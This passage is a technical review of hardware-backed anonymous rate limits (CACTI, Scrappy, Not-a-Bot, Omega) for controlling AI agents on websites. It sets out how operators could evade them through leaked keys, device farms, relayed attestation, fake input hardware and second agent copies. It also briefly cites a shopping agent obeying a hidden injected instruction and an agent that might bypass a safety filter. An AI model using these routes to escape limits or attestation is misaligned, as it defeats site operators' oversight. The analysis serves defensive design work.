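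Security chips can't run the scheme, however. It needs an RSA modulus of the form (2*p* + 1)(2*q* + 1), but most hardware supports only the ordinary *p* · *q*. It also needs a calculation with the secret key that the chips don't normally support. The modulus may not be a permanent obstacle, since Camenisch and colleagues mention other signatures that could replace the RSA-based ones. But chip makers would still have to add the scheme to their products, whereas TPMs already support DAA. Catarineu and colleagues, who didn't use security chips, also preferred DAA because it was well reviewed, being standardized, and available in efficient software.

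This choice has drawbacks. A Scrappy site can reject a repeated signature but can't find out who sent it. The 2006 scheme also limits a user's total across all sites, provided the sites share a database of used tokens. Each Scrappy signature covers the name of one site, so an agent that posts one advertisement on each of a thousand forums never repeats a value of N, though CACTI's global list could catch it.

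### What each version trusts

The TPM version works on existing hardware. The chip generates the signing key and keeps it inside, and the endorsement key distinguishes the chip from all others. TPMs simulated in software, which many virtual machines use, don't qualify because they have no valid endorsement key. Akama and colleagues would accept a simulated TPM only if it were cryptographically tied to a unique physical device.

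The security-token version runs on a SoloKey, a small USB device for logging in to websites. The researchers modified its firmware because they found no token on the market that supported the form of DAA they needed. The specification from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind these tokens, prohibits basenames for privacy reasons. Existing tokens share their attestation keys with many others, so a group manager couldn't tell them apart. The researchers assume that each future token will have its own key.

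The phone version relies most on its hardware. Android had no way to use a DAA key inside protected hardware, so the app stores the signing key in an encrypted file and briefly decrypts it into ordinary memory for each signature. The phone's TEE protects only the key that decrypts that file. A manager would tell phones apart by serial numbers that the TEE attests. Akama and colleagues infer from Android's documentation that many phones share the key that signs these attestations. Anyone who extracted that key could invent serial numbers and enrol phones that don't exist. The researchers therefore concede that the rate limit on phones depends on the security of the TEE.

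The token and phone prototypes start with a credential already in place, so only the TPM prototype carries out the enrolment that the limit depends on.

### What happens when keys leak

Akama and colleagues state in the abstract of the Scrappy paper that the rate limit is "unaffected even if the hardware security device is compromised". To test this, they consider what a thief could do with each of the device's keys.

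A thief might extract the endorsement key while a new PC is in transit and enrol with the group manager before the buyer does. The thief could then make valid proofs without the chip. When the buyer tries to enrol, the manager refuses because it has already admitted that certificate, which reveals the theft. The buyer loses access to the system, but the site still accepts only one action per window from the thief and the buyer together. If the manager admitted the buyer anyway, the buyer's signatures would stay private, because the endorsement key doesn't reveal the signing key, but one chip would then have two credentials and so two allowances.

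A leaked signing key does more harm to its owner. A thief can calculate N for any site and window, and so identify the owner's signatures in any site's logs. The thief can also use up the owner's allowance by reaching the site before the owner does. The site's limit still holds, because the thief's signature and the owner's contain the same N. This key is harder to steal, since the TPM creates it only after the owner has the device and stores it in tamper-resistant memory.

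If both keys leak, the owner loses privacy and the thief can forge proofs in the owner's name, but the site still accepts only one such proof per window. The thief might try to use the endorsement key to enrol a second signing key, and the manager has to refuse.

The limit still holds because the manager issues one credential per endorsement key and the site accepts one signature per credential. As in CACTI, owners who reset their devices need to enrol again, and Akama and colleagues propose that the manager limit how often they can do so. But if the manager allows three enrolments, a dishonest owner can claim two resets and end up with three working credentials, whether or not any key has leaked. Catarineu and colleagues' system periodically replaces the issuer's key, which makes all old credentials expire. A Scrappy manager could do the same and allow only one enrolment per replacement,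 but honest owners would then have to wait for the next replacement after a reset.

Revocation helps less because a DAA revocation list contains the leaked signing keys themselves, so the manager can block a key only after someone has found it. The owner may be unable to supply the key, because a TPM is built to keep it from leaving the chip.

### One allowance for every key

Scrappy's guarantee applies to each key separately. Someone with a thousand endorsement keys can enrol a thousand times and make a thousand accepted requests per window at every site. A thief who stole devices in transit, as Akama and colleagues describe, could get a large number of them without buying any. A leak of the key a manufacturer uses to certify its chips would be worse, because anyone who obtained it could create as many endorsement keys as they wanted. The paper excludes this case by assuming that manufacturers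 issue one key per device.

The researchers expect the price of hardware to discourage people from buying large numbers of devices. They put a TPM chip at about $20, so a thousand would cost $20,000, against $0.50 to $1 for a thousand solved text CAPTCHAs. This comparison overstates Scrappy's deterrent, because a solved CAPTCHA works once while a chip can produce a new proof in every window. With the prototype's one-minute windows, a thousand chips could make 1.44 million accepted requests a day on a single site. Solving that many CAPTCHAs would cost $1,440 a day at $1 per thousand, so the chips would pay for themselves in two weeks, not counting the machines needed to run them. With one-hour windows, it would take more than two years. The deterrent is much stronger for sites that allow few actions, though someone who uses the chips on many sites at once would recover the cost sooner.

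Scrappy can also work with something cheaper than a chip. In *Scrappy (and View of Applying to Web)* (2024), slides for a web standards group, Akama, publishing as akakou, suggests letting each manager decide how to identify users. Maganis, Shi and colleagues, in *Opaak*, had earlier built an anonymous rate limiter on mobile phones that relied on the scarcity of phone numbers. But at the average prices the Cambridge team found for fake-account verification, a user could get each extra allowance for about ten cents from a manager that accepted a British phone number as proof of uniqueness. Akama and colleagues recommend that sites choose managers by how hard it is to obtain the devices they accept.

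### Managers and windows that sites and users can't take on trust

Each manager checks only its own list of endorsement keys, so a device that joins four managers gets four credentials. A site that accepts all four will grant the device four actions per window without being able to link them. Nakatsuka and colleagues encourage CACTI users to join several authorities, so that new ones can enter the system and nobody is locked in to a single provider. In Scrappy, joining several managers would multiply a device's allowance. Akama and colleagues suggest that a ticket seller accept only one manager, while a site that can tolerate some extra actions might accept many to reach more users.

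A dishonest manager could issue many credentials to one device. The site would receive valid signatures that never match, just as it would from many honest visitors. The researchers rely on other people to discover the fraud, after which sites would stop accepting that manager's members. They assume that a rational manager would stay honest to keep the public's trust. Cryptography protects users' privacy by preventing the manager from connecting a signature to an endorsement key, even with a site's help. However, the manager could put a user in a group of one, where every signature would identify that user, so the researchers advise joining a large, reputable group.

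Sites can misuse the windows to track people. Suppose a site gives one visitor a year-long window and everyone else the usual hour. If it later suspects that that visitor has returned, it sends the year-long window again. The client's software finds the pair in its log and refuses to sign, which confirms the suspicion. A site could do something similar with a window that has already passed or one that overlaps the long one.

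Akama and colleagues argue that client software can detect these tricks because the protocol requires windows to cover the present time and not overlap. But in the steps they list, the client searches its log only for an identical pair, so a programmer would have to add a check for overlaps. That check also comes too late if the client has already signed for the year-long window, because refusing the next one reveals what the site was trying to learn. The client needs to reject the long window when it first arrives, so it needs a way to find out what length is normal for the site.

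The slides by akakou propose solving this by having the site state the length of its windows in its security certificate and the manager put the group's public key in its own. Public logs already record such certificates through a system called Certificate Transparency, so anyone could check whether a site or manager was treating some users differently. The slides list one limitation, which is that a site couldn't easily change its windows.

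### Scrappy and CACTI after a leak

Suppose a site allows one search an hour, and an agent's operator extracts the signing key from a machine it owns. Under CACTI, the operator could sign proofs for a thousand searches in that hour. The provisioning authority could revoke the key if it had one signature made with it, but the proofs are unlinkable, so the site can't tell which ones to report. Nakatsuka and colleagues point out that the authority could instead revoke every key in the group and make all members enrol again. Under Scrappy, the operator's second search in that hour fails even if nobody has noticed the leak.

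| | CACTI | Scrappy |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the count | The client, whose TEE checks it | The site, for one window at a time |
| What the site learns | Whether the client is within the threshold | Whether the device has already used this window |
| Limits a site can set | Any number over any period, on one site or across several | One action per fixed window on that site |
| What one leaked signing key costs the site | Unlimited accepted actions until revocation | At most one accepted action per window |

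## What the count misses when the agent runs outside the boundary

Scrappy protects a site's limit even after a key leaks, but like CACTI it counts signatures, not what an agent does.

The number of signatures equals the number of actions the agent takes only if the site demands a proof for every action, the agent can use only one counter, and nothing else uses that counter. The site controls the first condition, but common practice doesn't meet it. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) notes that mail services require a CAPTCHA when someone opens an account and then accept whatever mail the account sends. A service that used rate-proofs the same way would limit how fast an agent opens accounts, but not how much mail it sends from them. The other two conditions depend on where the agent runs.

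### An agent on its user's laptop

Suppose an agent runs on a laptop whose TEE keeps the count, and the ticket site from the earlier example allows five searches an hour and turns away anyone without a proof. A valid proof shows that the laptop is within its five searches for that hour, whether a person or an agent made them. If the user has already searched twice by hand, the agent has three searches left, and two agents on the laptop would share those three.

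The limit works roughly as intended for site operators protecting their servers or ticket stock, since they have little reason to care whether a person or a program made the searches. But the proof looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't help operators who want a stricter limit for agents than for people.

The proof also doesn't confine the agent to the laptop, so the operator can run another copy elsewhere. If the site has a fallback for clients without proofs, as CACTI assumes, that copy doesn't need a TEE.

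### An agent in a data centre

An agent running on a platform's server may have no hardware counter to use. Without one, it sends no proof, and the hardware doesn't limit how often it acts. If the platform uses the TEEs in its own servers, it has to decide how many agents share a counter, and neither obvious choice works well.

One counter per server is too strict. Cloud companies increasingly offer confidential virtual machines, in which the processor shields a whole virtual computer from the company that hosts it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) puts the maximum at about 500 of these machines per server with AMD's version, SEV-SNP. If 500 users' agents shared one server's counter, the ticket site would accept five searches an hour from all 500 users combined.

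One counter per virtual machine is too loose, because a valid proof would bound only what one virtual machine does, and the platform can start another at any time. Each user would get five searches, and the server 2,500, but the platform could give a favoured user ten virtual machines and so fifty searches.

The agent could instead send its signature requests to the user's laptop at home. The site would then get the same limit per laptop, provided the laptop is on. Platforms can also vouch for their users without any special hardware, but the site then has to trust the platform.

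### One agent with many devices

An operator with several genuine devices can let one agent use them all. If *D* is the number of devices and *k* is the number of actions the site accepts from each device per window, then

accepted actions per window ≤ *D* × *k*.

An agent with 200 devices, each limited to five searches an hour, can make 1,000 accepted searches an hour, or 24,000 a day. Every search carries a valid proof from sound hardware that has stayed within its limit. If a device can enrol with a second authority that the site trusts, the site may count it as two devices.

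The site can't fix this by lowering *k*. If it allows one search an hour, the fleet still gets 200 times as many searches as an honest visitor with one laptop. The site also can't recognise the fleet from its proofs, because unlinkable signatures from 200 devices in one warehouse look like signatures from 200 households. CACTI's global list doesn't help either, since each device keeps its own list.

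Nakatsuka and colleagues consider such farms infeasible because each enclave stops signing at the threshold and would have to enrol again to continue, and because devices cost far more than solved CAPTCHAs. When they wrote in 2020, a low-end processor with SGX cost about $70, while the cheapest solving service charged $1.80 per 1,000 puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA. The threshold limits each device but not *D*, so their argument depends on the price of devices.

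As with the TPM chips in Scrappy, this compares a one-off purchase with a running cost. For $70, an operator could have about 39,000 CAPTCHAs solved, and how soon the processor becomes the cheaper option depends on how many proofs it can use:

| How the operator uses the processor | Accepted actions a day | Days until it beats the solving service |
|---|---|---|
| One site that allows five an hour | 120 | 324 |
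| Ten sites that each allow five an hour | 1,200 | 32 |
| Any number of sites, if SGX's hardware counter allows 100 proofs a day | 100 | 389 |

So the argument holds for a while if the hardware counter works and each of its periods lasts a day. But over three years at 100 proofs a day, the processor would sign about 110,000 proofs at $0.64 per thousand, roughly a third of the CAPTCHA price. Electricity and the rest of the computer would add to that cost. The slow payback doesn't make such a farm infeasible.

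The comparison has also changed since 2020, because AI models now solve many CAPTCHAs themselves and Intel has withdrawn SGX from its consumer processors. An operator would have to find older chips or use servers, which can be rented by the hour. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an agent in a TEE on an Amazon cloud machine that rents for $0.192 an hour. At the 2020 price, that would pay for 107 solved CAPTCHAs. If each site allows five actions an hour, the machine has to work on 22 sites at once to be cheaper than paying for CAPTCHAs. Renting would therefore save money for someone who posts advertisements on a thousand forums, but not for someone after tickets from a single site.

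These figures apply only if the provisioning authority enrols rented machines and can recognise the physical machine behind each rental. If it can't recognise the machine, an operator could rent a TEE for an hour, use its allowance, and then rent what looks like a new one, which would cut the price of a "device" from $70 to about 20 cents.

An operator may not have to pay for hardware if they use other people's machines, a case that CACTI leaves out of scope. In 2009, Gummadi and colleagues described 100,000 machines as comparable to the median botnet (a network of infected computers under one controller). If each machine had a suitable TEE, the ticket site's limit would allow a botnet of that size 500,000 searches an hour.

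Some owners might take part willingly. Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019) warned in *TEEvil* that people could lease their online accounts to strangers for money, so activity from a real person's account may not be that person's own.

### Which machine is answering

A borrowed device works because attestation doesn't show that the genuine TEE is inside the machine connected to the website. A client can forward the website's request to a different machine and return that machine's answer, which will have a valid signature.

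Nakatsuka and colleagues point to presence attestation as a countermeasure. In *Presence attestation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed three schemes to help people tell whether the trusted program they expect is running on the device in front of them. Each scheme makes the user part of the check, with as little effort as possible. One relies on sight, one on location and one on the surrounding scene.

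This check suits someone who wants to know whether their own computer is sound, since they have good reason to carry it out honestly. In a rate limit, the person next to the machine may be the one borrowing devices. Needing a person is also awkward when an agent works while its user is asleep. And if the check succeeds, it shows only that the TEE is near the person, while the agent may still be in a data centre.

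Recent work on cloud servers treats the same gap as a serious threat. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ranks relaying to another, honest machine as the main danger for a customer who wants to know where a confidential virtual machine runs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers a verifier that receives a genuine attestation from one machine together with an organisation's certificates and fails to notice that they don't belong together. It proposes that organisations endorse the machines they manage. A website could use such endorsements to accept only servers from known platforms, but it would then have to trust each platform to be honest about its own machines.

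*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no person or organisation. Protected programs on the same machine can derive a shared secret key that programs on other machines cannot. The verifier sends a random number, which one protected program encrypts with this key. A second, which the client application calls, has to decrypt it. If someone has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

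For a rate limit, this check would make it harder to borrow a TEE without also running the client application on the borrowed machine. But an agent can operate the application remotely, as an office worker uses a remote desktop. The check would still pass because the application and the TEE are on the same machine, even though the agent is running elsewhere.

### Tying a request to a keypress

Another way to narrow the gap is to sign a request only if someone has just touched the device. Gummadi and colleagues' system, Not-a-Bot, does this with a small program that runs beneath the operating system and monitors the keyboard and mouse. Before opening a page, the browser sends the web address to this program. The program signs it only if a key press or mouse click arrived within the past second, and it waits at least a second between signatures. Each signature covers the content of one request,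 and the server stores it temporarily to prevent reuse. The signatures are anonymous and use an extension of DAA.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers took a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel and combined them with recorded spam, fraudulent clicks on advertisements and floods of web requests. They assumed the worst case, in which malware on each computer waits for its user to type or click and then collects as many signatures as the rules allow. Even so, they estimated that:

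- the spam that gets past a well-tuned filter would fall by more than 92%;
- a busy web server could move 89% of the flood to the back of the queue;
- an advertising company could reject more than 87% of the fraudulent clicks.

No legitimate message or click was affected in any of the three tests. The results come from overlaying one set of records on another. The "floods" were sudden rushes of ordinary visitors, which the researchers argue are indistinguishable from real floods at an overloaded server.

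The percentages are high because the malware of the time sent far more than people typed. Not-a-Bot cites bots that sent tens of thousands of spam messages within a few hours. The system slows such a program to the pace of its user, but a minute of steady typing could still yield up to 60 signatures, and an agent that runs five searches an hour needs only five signatures. The system would therefore be much less effective against an agent that works at a moderate rate than it was against spam.

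Not-a-Bot also comes close to limiting agents by letting users approve signatures in advance for a script that will send mail later. They press a reserved key combination and enter how many signatures the script may have. The trusted program keeps these approvals in its own memory and releases each one only for a specific message. A user could in principle grant an agent twenty actions this way. However, malware that impersonates the script could take the approvals, and the user would find out only when some went missing. Because the user picks the number, the website would still need its own limit.

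Later designs tried to establish what the person meant to do. VButton (Li and colleagues, 2018) uses ARM TrustZone on phones to give the secure world sole control of the display and touch sensor while a confirmation button is on the screen. A remote server can then verify that the tap came from the real button. In *Using Inputs and Context to Verify User Intentions in Internet Services* (2019), Shuang, Huang and colleagues argued that neither Not-a-Bot nor VButton goes far enough. Under Not-a-Bot, typing in one program could make a forged payment in another look like the user's own, and malware that controls only the ordinary part of the display could still mislead a VButton user about what the button does.

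The Attested Intentions design records both the input and the screen. Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob $100, and malware hides one of the zeros as she types. She sees $10, adds another zero, and sends $1,000. To prevent this, a trusted layer beneath the operating system captures her keystrokes, her mouse movements and a continuous recording of the display. An enclave compares the recording with the page that the payment service sent, and checks that what she typed appears correctly. If everything matches, the enclave itself creates and sends the payment request. The recording never leaves her computer.

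The paper presents a design but no measurements. The design compares images pixel by pixel, which fails when a computer smooths its fonts differently. It also forbids copy and paste, backspace, auto-complete and on-screen keyboards during a protected session, because the trusted layer can't track them reliably.

All three systems protect users from malware on their own devices. The user of an AI agent, however, wants the program's requests to go through. An agent that moves the pointer through the operating system produces no signal from the physical mouse, so a strict check would refuse its requests. But the user can pre-approve those requests in Not-a-Bot, or let the agent use signatures obtained through the user's own typing. A device that the computer recognizes as a keyboard could also type for the agent. Attested Intentions would then record real input on an unaltered page, and the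 check would succeed.

Gummadi and colleagues explicitly assume that users won't build custom input hardware, and Shuang and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the keyboard or mouse. Shuang and colleagues also consider online exams, where the candidate may be the one cheating, and concede that they can guarantee nothing if the candidate tampers with the hardware. A website that wants to limit agents has the same problem, because the person at the computer may be the one evading the limit. Even if nobody tampers with the hardware, a person might type what an agent tells them to.

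### Moving the agent inside the boundary

When the agent runs outside the protected hardware, an obvious response is to move it inside. Bodea and colleagues do this with Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and runs the AI model on an Nvidia graphics processor with similar protection.

Omega's measurements cover much more than a counting program. The processor measures a small monitor before the machine starts, and this monitor then measures the software that loads after it. Omega then measures the agent's code, the AI model, any weights that adapt the model, and the policy the agent must follow. For each task, it also measures the user's input and the result, and returns a signed report that covers all these measurements. Measuring the model takes 15.6 seconds, so Omega reuses earlier measurements of parts that haven't changed. Measuring the input and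 result adds only about 0.2 seconds.

The agents have no direct access to the network. To use an outside tool, an agent must ask a supervising program, which checks the request against the policy and records it in a log that reveals tampering. A trusted counter protects Omega's stored data against rollback. The policy can cap how often an agent calls a given function. In one example, a shopping agent reads a hidden instruction that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a policy that permits one purchase blocks the second.

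This comes closer than CACTI or Scrappy to counting what an agent does, because the agent can't act without passing the counter. A valid report bounds the number of tool calls by that agent under that policy. A website would still have to check that the calls correspond to the actions it wants to limit, since one call to a browsing tool might load forty pages. To set an hourly limit, it would also need a count that carries over between tasks. Omega's reports go to the agent's user, so the website would have to ask for them and require a policy it accepts.

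The prototype doesn't yet enforce the separation this depends on. Omega's design uses the processor's privilege levels to keep agents away from the supervising program, but Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without those levels and without the measured start-up. They estimated from a separate test that the missing isolation would add very little delay.

Jin and colleagues do not measure the agent itself. They want to let a developer prove that an agent's answers passed through a published safety filter, without revealing how the agent works. The TEE measures a wrapper program that contains the filter and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The developer's private agent loads after this measurement. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer.

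If a wrapper like this held a counter instead of the filter, a site could check the count without learning anything about the agent. This would work only if the agent couldn't break out of the wrapper. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter, and suggest that developers supply only prompts, not code. Their agent also calls an AI model and other services outside the TEE, so part of it runs outside the boundary. Signing took about 0.1 seconds per answer, and running inside the TEE made the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower.

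Other recent papers also distinguish what an agent is from what it does. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says that hardware can attest a whole virtual machine, including the agent's software, the model's weights and the context in which it runs, but that verified hardware alone is not enough to govern an agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a complementary technique for attesting that a particular model produced a particular output. A survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), describes a system in which TEEs show which code is running and a shared ledger records what it did.

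### The second copy

Even a perfect record of one agent doesn't show whether its operator runs another. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify Omega's attestation protocol. They showed that whenever a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed that result. The proof doesn't rule out runs other than the reported one.

The difference is easy to state with sets. Let *L* be the actions in the attested log for one hour, and let *E* be all the actions that the operator's agents take on the site in that hour. A valid report can show that

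*L* ⊆ *E* and |*L*| ≤ *k*,

meaning that the logged actions really happened and that there were at most *k* of them. To limit the operator, the site needs |*E*| ≤ *k*. That follows only if *E* contains nothing outside *L*, and no measurement of the first agent can establish this.

Suppose an operator runs a shopping agent in a confidential virtual machine, where it makes five searches an hour and logs each one. The operator also runs a copy on an ordinary server, where it makes five hundred searches an hour. The attested log is still accurate, but it covers only the agent in the virtual machine. Jin and colleagues tested whether their system could detect an altered filter, signature or answer, and it detected every attempt. Running a second copy alters none of these, so checks of this kind would not detect it.

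The site can block the copy on the ordinary server by refusing every request without a proof. But the operator can then start a second confidential virtual machine, which measures the same code, keeps its own log and accurately reports five searches. Omega makes adding an agent faster. A new agent joins a confidential virtual machine that is already running, so it starts about 180 times faster than a new machine would. To limit the operator, the site would have to tie each allowance to something scarce, such as a physical chip or a paid account. The bound would then be *D* × *k* again, where *D* is the number of chips or accounts.

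A party that can observe all the agents can detect more than a website can. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for supercomputing clusters that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do, and looks for patterns across agents that share the cluster. This could reveal a task that someone has split among several agents to stay under a limit. A website sees only the requests that reach it, and anonymous proofs deliberately remove the information that would link those requests.

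## What the prototypes measured

CACTI and Scrappy have working prototypes, which their designers tested for speed, data use and storage. None of the tests involved an AI agent. The CACTI tests also left out the hardware counter that protects the record against rollback, and published measurements of such counters suggest this omission matters more than any of the timings.

### A quarter of a second, mostly for one signature

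Nakatsuka and colleagues tested CACTI in 2020 on a small Intel desktop computer with a Pentium Silver J5005 processor and 4 GB of memory. They averaged ten runs of two demanding cases, one with a very long list and the other with many lists. The total times cover everything from when the site starts preparing its request until it has verified the answer, except time on the network.

| Step | 10,000 timestamps in one list | 4,096 lists with one timestamp each |
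|---|---|---|
| Site signs its request | 6.3 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Browser extension passes data back and forth | 15.2 ms | 15.2 ms |
| Client software reads the database | 7.7 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Enclave checks the record and signs | 181.7 ms | 157.4 ms |
| Client software updates the database | 1.0 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Site verifies the rate-proof | 27.3 ms | 27.3 ms |
| Total | 239.2 ms | 210.0 ms |

The enclave accounts for about three-quarters of each total, and the EPID group signature takes most of that time. Fetching and checking 10,000 timestamps takes only about 40 ms, excluding the signatures. Few sites would need that many. If a site allows five searches an hour, for example, the enclave never has more than five timestamps to count.

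The researchers suggest hiding some of the delay by letting the enclave work while the user reads the approval notice. They say this would cut the total to 175 ms, "1/3 of the latency reported". These figures are inconsistent, because 175 ms is nearly three-quarters of 239 ms, and the two steps they say would remain take less than 30 ms. The change also wouldn't help an agent whose requests need no approval.

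According to the paper, a person takes about 10 seconds to solve an image CAPTCHA, and the version of Google's reCAPTCHA that monitors visitors' behavior takes about 400 ms. CACTI is faster than both, at least without its counter.

### Less data for the client, more work for the site

CACTI adds 1.92 kB of traffic per check. Nakatsuka and colleagues measured 80.50 kB for behaviour-based reCAPTCHA and 169.02 kB for image-based reCAPTCHA, so CACTI saves 97.6% and 98.9% respectively. In the abstract, they claim a saving of "over 98%" compared with current CAPTCHA systems, which is true only of the image-based kind. The figure they give in the evaluation, "at least a 97% reduction", is correct for both.

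The site, however, has to do more computing than it would with a CAPTCHA. Signing the request and verifying the proof take 33.6 ms together, so one core of the test machine could handle about 30 visitors a second. Google doesn't disclose how much server time reCAPTCHA uses, so the researchers compared CACTI with two open-source CAPTCHA libraries. These took 1.4 to 2.2 ms to generate an image puzzle and 13.3 ms to generate an audio one. CACTI takes between 2.5 and 24 times as long.

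### Scrappy on three devices

Akama and colleagues tested the client side of Scrappy on a laptop with a TPM, on the same laptop with a SoloKey security token, and on a Pixel 6a phone. A server with two 32-core processors verified the proofs. The results, published in 2024, are mostly averages of 20 measurements.

| Operation | Cryptography | Database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM signs | 236 ms | 7.16 ms | 243 ms |
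| Security token signs | 2,764 ms | 7.16 ms | 2,771 ms |
| Phone signs | 23 ms | 3.4 ms | 26.4 ms |
| Server verifies | 73.7 ms | 10.4 ms | 84.1 ms |
| Server verifies, with 50 revoked keys | 141 ms | 10.4 ms | 151.4 ms |

Signing takes most of the time in every client measurement. The TPM is ten times faster than the token even though their processors run at similar speeds, and the researchers suspect this is because the TPM has circuits designed for DAA. The phone is the fastest and least protected version because its main processor signs with a key held briefly in ordinary memory.

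These times may be optimistic. Akama and colleagues used the elliptic curve BN256 because their TPM supports no other suitable curve. They note that security experts recommend the larger BN638, and computing with larger numbers generally takes longer.

The server takes 84.1 ms to verify each proof, so it can verify about 12 a second on one core, or roughly 760 if the work spread perfectly over all 64 cores. It looks for a repeat in its log before it checks the signature, so it can reject an agent's second request with little computation. A forged proof with a made-up value would pass the log check, and the server would have to run the full verification.

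Each revoked key adds about 1.3 ms, because the server has to compare the signature with every key on the list. The researchers chose 50 revoked keys because that is the most EPID allows on one list, and they consider so many revocations highly unlikely. After a large leak, many more keys could be revoked. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, 1,000 revoked keys would add about 1.3 seconds to every verification. The CACTI paper gives no timings with revoked keys.

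Storage is a smaller concern. A server log with 100,000 entries takes up 6.64 MB.

Akama and colleagues also compare proof generation in CACTI, at 211.9 ms, with 243 ms for Scrappy's TPM. They took the CACTI figure from the earlier paper instead of running CACTI themselves. The two measurements used different machines, and only the CACTI figure includes the browser extension, so the comparison doesn't show which design is faster.

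### One request at a time

Both teams timed isolated requests. Akama and colleagues filled their logs with artificial entries to imitate a busy site, but neither paper reports a test with many clients connecting at once. Neither team put its system on a public website, and Akama and colleagues list real-world deployment as future work. They released code only for the TPM version.

Nobody tried to cheat the running prototypes. The papers use written arguments to show that clients can't forge proofs or exceed their limits. Such arguments are a reasonable basis for cryptography, but they don't catch programming mistakes. The papers also don't estimate how much abuse the systems would stop or how often they would refuse honest visitors, though Gummadi and colleagues did test their system's rules on recorded spam and click fraud.

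Slow signing hardware weakly limits how fast an agent can act across many sites, because the device has to sign for each site separately. Based on the measured timings, posting one advertisement on each of a thousand forums would require roughly four minutes of signing on Scrappy's TPM, 46 minutes on the token and 26 seconds on the phone. Scrappy has no other limit that applies across all sites. An operator who had extracted the signing key could avoid this limit by signing on a faster computer.

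### The time a counter would add

Unlike Scrappy, CACTI needs a monotonic counter, which its SGX prototype lacked. Nakatsuka and colleagues left a version for ARM TrustZone, which would have covered phones, to future work. They expected to adapt their code with few changes once the development kit supported TrustZone.

Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured the missing counter delays in *ROTE*. SGX took 80 to 250 ms to increment a counter and 60 to 140 ms to read one, depending on the computer model. CACTI's procedure requires reading the counter to check that the stored record is current, then incrementing it to protect the new record. These two steps would add 140 to 390 ms, for a total of 350 to 630 ms.

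Other measurements are somewhat lower. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports an average of 60 ms per increment on Windows. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) reports about 40 ms per verified write to an external counter, tested on the same processor model as CACTI's. Even without a separate read, adding a 60 ms increment would raise CACTI's faster case from 210 to 270 ms. The "less than 0.25 sec" in CACTI's abstract therefore applies to a system whose owner could restore an old record undetected.

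Half a second is still acceptable for a person. It is also acceptable for most agents, because the prototype already allows only one proof per second from each list.

### How many proofs before the counter wears out

Wear is more serious. SGX's counters depend on flash memory, which tolerates a limited number of writes, and every CACTI proof uses one.

Nakatsuka and colleagues cite a limit of 100 increments per period, but it may not apply to SGX enclaves. Their source, Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, covers applets, which are small programs that run in the chipset's management engine, and doesn't mention enclaves. If the limit does apply, an agent making one proof a second would reach it in under two minutes. Restarting the computer lifts the limit, so it slows wear but can't be relied on to limit how often an agent acts.

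Some evidence suggests that enclaves had a looser limit. Matetic and colleagues report that the memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes, which would take 10,500 periods at 100 writes per period. But Cen and Zhang explain that SGX's counter service relies on an applet in the management engine, so the limit might have applied indirectly. The Apache Software Foundation's documentation for an SGX development kit says that SGX restricts the rate of counter operations to prevent wear and may return "busy" for several minutes, but it gives no number. An SGX machine could therefore probably sign more than a hundred proofs a day, though nobody has published how many more.

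The TPM, which some cloud companies use instead, wears out too. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) puts TPM counters at about 10 increments a second and a lifetime of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. If nothing else used the counter and no rate limit intervened, it would last this long:

| Proofs from one device, all sites combined | SGX counter | TPM counter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 29 years | 8 to 38 years |
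| 1,000 a day | 2.9 years | 10 months to 3.8 years |
| One a second | 12 days | 3.5 to 16 days |

A person using the counter to skip CAPTCHAs would replace the computer long before the counter failed. An agent that works all day could wear out the counter within two weeks, even while staying within every site's limit. A server that signs for many agents would have the same problem, even if each agent were slow.

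SGX counters can also be lost before they wear out. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling SGX's software, or removing the battery that preserves the computer's basic settings, deleted all of them.

### What could take the counter's place

After Intel withdrew the counter service from Linux, SGX developers had to find their own substitutes. Apache says that one release of its kit offers the call that creates a counter only in simulation mode, which gives no hardware protection.

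A more durable option is the protected area of eMMC, a type of built-in flash storage. *CRISP* (2024) describes a storage system that uses an eMMC counter on a small USB computer because the counter lasts much longer and responds faster than the other products the system's designers considered. CACTI could use an eMMC counter if the enclave could communicate with it securely.

ROTE avoids flash memory for routine updates by having several machines keep counters for one another. When an enclave changes its record, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on the other machines. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from them and rejects any file with an older value. An update took 1 to 2 ms on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds when the machines were far apart.

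This would suit an agent platform with many servers better than a laptop at home. Matetic and colleagues state that an attacker can still defeat the protection by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. ROTE was designed for an owner who wants to protect an application from attackers. With a rate limit, however, the platform may itself want to lower the count, and it may own every machine in the group. A site would have more reason to trust the count if someone else owned some of the machines.

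### A counter doesn't stop a second copy of the enclave

A working counter also has to be read at the right moments. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) point out that SGX lets a machine's owner run many copies of the same enclave at once. The copies can all open the same sealed files, and SGX offers no way to tell them apart. The researchers examined 72 published SGX designs and found 14 that an attacker could exploit this way, including three that already used a monotonic counter against rollback.

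CACTI was not among the 72. If two copies of its enclave could each keep a separate list for the same site, the device would get twice its allowance. The procedure in the CACTI paper should prevent this, because the enclave reads the counter for every proof. After one copy signs and raises the counter, the other should detect that its record is out of date.

To save time, the prototype can keep the tree of lists in the enclave's memory and compare each request with that tree. A programmer who added a counter to this version could easily make the mistake of reading the counter only when the enclave starts. This would save 60 to 140 ms per proof, but the trees in two running copies of the enclave could diverge undetected.

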